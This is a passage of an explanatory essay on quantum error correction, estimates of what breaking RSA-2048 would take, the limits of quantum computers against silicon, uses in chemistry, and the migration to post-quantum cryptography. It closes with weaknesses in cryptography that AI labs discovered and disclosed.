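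Qubits also suffer phase errors, which change the sign of an amplitude, so a full code has to check for both kinds. The surface code does this on a square grid. Its distance *d* is the smallest number of errors that can corrupt the logical qubit unnoticed, and the logical error rate is roughly:

logical error rate ∝ (*p* / *p*ₜₕ)^((*d*+1)/2)

Here *p*ₜₕ is the threshold, around 1 percent. If the physical error rate is half the threshold, raising the distance by 2 cuts the logical error rate in half. If the physical error rate is twice the threshold, the same change doubles the logical error rate, because the extra qubits add more errors than they help to correct.

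Below the threshold, errors fall exponentially with distance, while the number of qubits grows only with the square of the distance. Kurzweil's worry no longer applies, as long as engineers can keep *p* low as machines grow.

### Willow

In December 2024, Google published *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, the first convincing demonstration that making a surface code larger can lower its error rate. The team used the 105-qubit Willow chip to store one logical qubit at distances of 3, 5 and 7, with distance 7 taking 101 physical qubits. Each step up in distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, and at distance 7 the rate was 0.143 percent per error-correction cycle. A cycle took 1.1 microseconds. The logical qubit survived 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

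That is still one error every 700 cycles, and a code-breaking machine needs about one in 10¹⁵. If each step kept cutting errors by 2.14, getting there would take 37 more steps:

0.00143 / 2.14³⁷ ≈ 10⁻¹⁵

The distance would be 81, and one logical qubit would take about 13,400 physical qubits. Cutting the error rate by another factor of 1,000, enough to run a program 1,000 times as long, would then take only about 50 percent more physical qubits.

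Better physical qubits would help much more. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) assumes one error per 1,000 gates, about a third of the error rate of Willow's two-qubit gates. At that rate, a code distance of 25 is enough, and each logical qubit takes 1,352 physical qubits.

Willow stored a logical qubit but did not compute with it. In a separate test of longer, simpler codes, Google found bursts of errors about once an hour that affected many qubits at once. The formula assumes that errors are mostly independent, so engineers will have to eliminate such bursts before they can rely on the formula at error rates of 10⁻¹⁵.

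### Other machines

Two other teams have reported results like Willow's. In 2025 a Chinese team reported a distance-7 surface code on its Zuchongzhi 3.2 chip that cut errors by a factor of 1.4 per step. A Harvard-led team got below the threshold with up to 448 neutral atoms, held in place by lasers. Since the three machines use two very different kinds of qubit, the principle seems sound.

Quantinuum launched its Helios quantum computer in November 2025. Helios uses 98 trapped ions as qubits and makes about one error per 1,300 two-qubit gates. Quantinuum encoded 48 logical qubits in these ions, compared with Google's one, but counts of logical qubits mean little without their error rates. A code with two physical qubits per logical qubit can correct very few errors.

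The number of physical qubits alone does not show how much a quantum computer can do. In 2025, Caltech physicists trapped 6,100 atoms in one array and kept them in superposition for about 13 seconds, but they did not run a computation across the array. IBM's Condor chip had 1,121 qubits in 2023, and IBM then went back to smaller chips with fewer errors.

### The falling cost of breaking RSA on paper

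RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. In the common RSA-2048 version, the product has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a quantum computer with 20 million physical qubits could factor a number of this size in eight hours. In 2025, Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits, under the same assumptions about the hardware, by letting the calculation take most of a week.

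Much of the saving came from an old method for arithmetic with remainders. The number 99, for example, leaves 8 when divided by 13 and 14 when divided by 17, and no other number below 221 leaves that pair. A computer can therefore work on one small remainder at a time, without holding the whole number. Gidney also keeps only the leading digits of the result. With both changes, the algorithm needs about 1,400 logical qubits instead of 6,200.

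Most of those are idle at any given moment, so Gidney stores them in a denser code. The total is:

1,280 × 430 + 257 × 1,352 ≈ 898,000 physical qubits

The first term covers the idle qubits and the second covers the active ones, including the space where the machine makes Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1. It is the basic step of arithmetic on a quantum computer and one of the hardest gates to protect from errors.

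Later estimates changed either the algorithm or the hardware. Gidney's algorithm looks up a table entry for each of thousands of small primes, always at the same address. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) keeps his hardware but fetches the entries for several primes at once. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a machine designed around a superconducting circuit that rarely suffers bit flips, so its error-correcting code mainly has to handle phase errors. The Pinnacle design, from the start-up Iceberg Quantum, uses denser codes that need connections between distant qubits.

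| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | 898,000 | 5 days | 4.5 million |
| Sharma and Lau, smaller machine | 997,000 | 2.7 days | 2.7 million |
| Sharma and Lau, fastest | 3.2 million | 16 hours | 2.1 million |
| Pinnacle, with Sharma and Lau's circuit | 110,000 | 6 days | 0.7 million |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,600 | 3.1 days | 0.07 million |

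The last column multiplies qubits by time, and by that measure the progress from 2019 to 2025 looks less dramatic. Gidney's design needs about a twentieth of the qubits but only a third fewer qubit-days, so most of the saving in qubits came from running a smaller machine for longer. The gain since then is also smaller than it looks, because Sharma and Lau time some operations differently. By their method, Gidney's design takes 3.1 days, and theirs is 14 percent faster.

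Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits another tenfold without changing the hardware assumptions. That has held so far, since the much lower estimates all assume different hardware. The design by Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the cat-qubit company Alice & Bob, needs qubits that go about 100 years without a bit flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If a flip came once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

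Neutral-atom computers need fewer qubits but run slowly. Madelyn Cain and colleagues claimed in 2026 that Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 atoms. Sharma and Lau calculate that two of their compact designs would take 25 and 110 years to break RSA-2048, though a larger parallel version would take 97 days. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, split the work among six linked machines, but communication between them becomes a bottleneck.

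AI has begun to speed up this work. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for better circuits. Their result needs fewer than a billion Toffoli gates, compared with Gidney's 6.5 billion, but more logical qubits. Sharma and Lau also worked with AI agents. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes how agents wrote a formal, computer-checked version of the attack that leaves out noise. A circuit with fewer gates isn't always faster. Sharma and Lau's circuit with the fewest gates takes 26 hours, ten hours longer than their fastest.

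### Roadmaps

Gidney's design needs about 8,600 times as many qubits as Willow has, or 13 doublings. Google's main chips went from 53 qubits in 2019 to 105 in 2024, a single doubling in five years, because the company's engineers were mostly working on error rates. A machine of the size Gidney describes would arrive around 2038 if qubit counts doubled every year from 2024, or after 2050 if they doubled every two years.

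Manufacturers promise much faster growth. In its 2025 roadmap, IBM plans to build a machine called Starling in 2029, with 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million gates, and Blue Jay in 2033, with 2,000 logical qubits that can run a billion gates. Gidney's algorithm for breaking RSA-2048 needs about nine quantum runs, each using 1,399 logical qubits and roughly 700 million Toffoli gates. If IBM delivers on time and its gates are comparable to Toffolis, Blue Jay would be just about large enough to run the algorithm.

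IonQ's plan is harder to believe. It had a 100-qubit machine in 2025 and aimed for 2 million physical qubits by 2030, which would require doubling the number of qubits about every four months for five years.

Some warning should come before a quantum computer breaks RSA-2048. Pappalardo and colleagues propose a smaller test, attacking an obsolete 512-bit key exchange that ordinary computers can already break. This attack uses all the same components as one on RSA-2048 but needs only 208 logical qubits and about 5 million Toffoli gates. Starling would have enough gates but would be eight logical qubits short.

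A code-breaking quantum computer is plausible in the 2030s, but it depends on several companies' engineering going much better than it has so far. Estimates of how large such a machine must be also keep falling, so one that looked too small when its designers began might be large enough by the time they finish.

### Can quantum computers succeed silicon?

A quantum computer that could break RSA would be very slow at general-purpose computing. Gidney's design completes at most one Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds, or 40,000 a second. Adding two 16-bit numbers takes 15 Toffoli gates, so the machine could do at most about 2,700 additions a second. The PDP-8 minicomputer of 1965 did over 300,000, though on 12-bit numbers.

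Nvidia's B300 does 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second and costs about $55,000. To match its price-performance, the million-qubit machine would have to cost less than a ten-millionth of a dollar. If the machine cost the same as a B300, its speed would have to double 40 times to match it.

Quantum computers can therefore compete only where they need far fewer steps. Whether a given speed-up is enough depends on how long each step takes. Suppose a problem takes *M* steps on a quantum computer and *M*² on an ordinary chip, which is the quadratic speed-up of Grover's search. If the steps take *t*_Q and *t*_C, the two machines finish together when *M* × *t*_Q = *M*² × *t*_C, or *M* = *t*_Q / *t*_C. The time at which they break even is:

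*T* = *t*_Q² / *t*_C

Take a search in which checking one candidate takes 1,000 operations. A B300 checks 2.25 trillion candidates a second. If the quantum computer could do each operation with one Toffoli gate, a check would take 25 milliseconds, and break-even would come at:

*T* = 0.025² × 2.25 × 10¹² ≈ 1.4 × 10⁹ seconds, or 45 years

The B300 is faster on any search that takes less than 45 years. Most operations take more than one Toffoli gate, and if all 1,000 were 16-bit additions, the break-even time would be 10,000 years. The table also gives the results for larger speed-ups.

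| Steps on an ordinary chip | Break-even, one gate per operation | Break-even, 15 gates per operation |
|---|---|---|
| *M*² (quadratic) | 45 years | 10,000 years |
| *M*³ (cubic) | 1.6 hours | 4 days |
| *M*⁴ (quartic) | 1.6 minutes | 1 hour |

In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google (2021) also found that a quadratic speed-up would not be enough on early error-corrected machines, but that a quartic one might be. Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer (2023) made assumptions more generous to quantum computing in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*. They compared a single Nvidia A100 with a quantum computer whose 10,000 logical qubits could all do an operation every 10 microseconds. Even then, a quadratic speed-up would not let the quantum computer overtake the A100 within two weeks.

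They also pointed out that quantum computers read data slowly. Even if each of those 10,000 qubits read one bit per operation, the machine would read only a billion bits a second. A B300's memory is about 60,000 times as fast. Quantum computers would therefore be too slow for most of the data analysis that Naik expected to drive demand for computing.

Break-even time falls with the square of the quantum step time, so gates 100 times as fast would cut it from 45 years to less than two days. But a Toffoli gate would then take a quarter of a microsecond, which is less than one cycle of error correction in Gidney's design. Using more quantum computers doesn't help much either. Splitting Grover's search among 100 of them makes it only 10 times as fast, while 100 ordinary chips are 100 times as fast as one.

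A new technology also needs customers while it is still worse than the old one. The National Academies cite gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that makes faster transistors than silicon. Companies began working on gallium arsenide chips in the 1970s, but sales of silicon chips already paid for constant improvements to silicon. Companies needed sales of gallium arsenide chips to fund better manufacturing, but the chips couldn't win those sales until manufacturing improved, and they never became competitive for general computing.

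On a few problems, silicon can't match quantum computers at any price, an advantage gallium arsenide never had. But the best-established use of quantum computers is breaking encryption. Few customers can legally pay for that, and the market shrinks as people switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Quantum computing will probably have to earn its money from chemistry if it is to fund its own improvement as silicon did.

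### Chemistry and materials

Chemists want to know the energies of molecules, which determine how fast reactions run and which catalysts work. An exact calculation on an ordinary computer has to track how every electron's position depends on all the others, so the work grows very rapidly as molecules get larger. A quantum computer can represent the electrons directly. Its slow input is also not an obstacle here, because a molecule takes little data to describe and the answer may be a single number. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer considered chemistry and materials science among the most promising uses.

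The standard example is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Fertiliser factories do this at high temperature and pressure. In 2021, Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated that a quantum computer with 4 million physical qubits could calculate FeMoco's lowest energy in under four days.

But ordinary computers don't need to be exact. *Evaluating the evidence for exponential quantum advantage in ground-state quantum chemistry* (Seunghoon Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that approximate methods on ordinary computers do well on many molecules, and that preparing a good starting state for the quantum computer can be hard in the cases where those methods struggle. It concluded that nobody had yet shown an exponential quantum advantage across chemistry.

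Defenders can fairly answer that a smaller advantage would still be valuable, and that the case is stronger for simulating how a quantum system changes over time, where approximations break down sooner. But a more accurate energy calculation for FeMoco would not by itself improve fertiliser production, and AI models that predict the properties of molecules are improving quickly on ordinary chips. The most likely commercial quantum computer is a specialised instrument that a chemical company rents by the hour, while using ordinary chips for the rest of its computing.

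### Rebuilding the world's encryption

Naik expected a practical quantum computer to endanger many security protocols. Work to redesign encryption has already begun, before such a computer exists, because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. A message sent in December 2030 that must stay secret for ten years is at risk if a code-breaking machine arrives before December 2040.

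Signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are slightly less urgent because an attacker can't forge one until a capable quantum computer exists. But a satellite or a power station may run for decades with a signature check that nobody can update.

The US standards agency NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures. Both ML standards rely on lattice problems, which amount to solving a large set of linear equations in which each right-hand side is slightly wrong. School algebra can solve the equations without these errors, but nobody knows a fast method for solving them with the errors, even on a quantum computer.

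All three standards run on ordinary computers. Naik also thought that quantum computing would bring unbreakable protocols. Companies do sell equipment that sends keys as single particles of light, but governments have based the migration on new mathematics instead. For most users, the migration is a software update. The new keys are larger, at 1,184 bytes for a common version of ML-KEM compared with 32 for the method it replaces, and some older devices can't handle them.

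Quantum computers may break elliptic-curve encryption, which protects most web connections and Bitcoin, before they break RSA. The machine that Pappalardo and colleagues propose would break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in about an hour, compared with three days for RSA-2048, with about a third more qubits.

The deadlines have become stricter. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June, calls for federal agencies to switch their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. It also starts work on a rule that would hold contractors to the 2030 date. The order does not set a general federal deadline of 2030 or 2035, although some news reports described one.

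According to the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), new commercial products for military and intelligence networks must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and older systems that can't support them are due to be phased out by 2030. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Google is aiming to move its own systems to quantum-resistant encryption by 2029.

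The move to post-quantum cryptography has been uneven. The network company Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used post-quantum key exchange. Key exchange changed quickly because a few companies control most browsers and servers, so their updates reach billions of people. The switch to post-quantum signatures had barely started, since it involves every organisation that issues or checks a certificate. Factories, banks and hospitals with old equipment will probably take the longest.

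Naik was right that quantum computing would force people to replace infrastructure, but the change is narrower than in his scenario and began before large quantum computers were available, not after. Engineers are replacing the parts of programs that exchange keys and check signatures. Nearly all other software would stay as it is even if a large quantum computer went on sale tomorrow.

### Weaknesses found by AI

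The migration became more urgent on 2 December 2026, when three US agencies warned that AI companies had told them of discoveries, unrelated to quantum hardware, that affect some of the cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up the migration at once.

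The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) followed three days later. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected and that the public faces no immediate threat. Both companies moved up the migration of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

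A mathematical weakness can be more urgent than a quantum computer, because an attacker who rediscovers it may need only ordinary machines. The NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA for systems that can't yet change. The longer key would delay a quantum attack only slightly, since by Gidney's estimates breaking it takes 46 percent more logical qubits and about three times as many gates. Outsiders can't tell how much it would help against an undisclosed mathematical attack.

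AI has also raised doubts about the replacements. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. Days before the agencies' warning, Anthropic published separate results on lattices. It found no practical way to break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. According to the joint statement, the newly disclosed weaknesses are unrelated to that work.

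Delaying the move to lattices would be a mistake, because the older systems have a known quantum attack and some may now have one that runs on ordinary computers. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend hybrid encryption during the transition, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. For signatures, SLH-DSA is another safeguard because it doesn't use lattices. If organisations design their systems so that algorithms can be swapped, the next replacement will also be much cheaper than this one.
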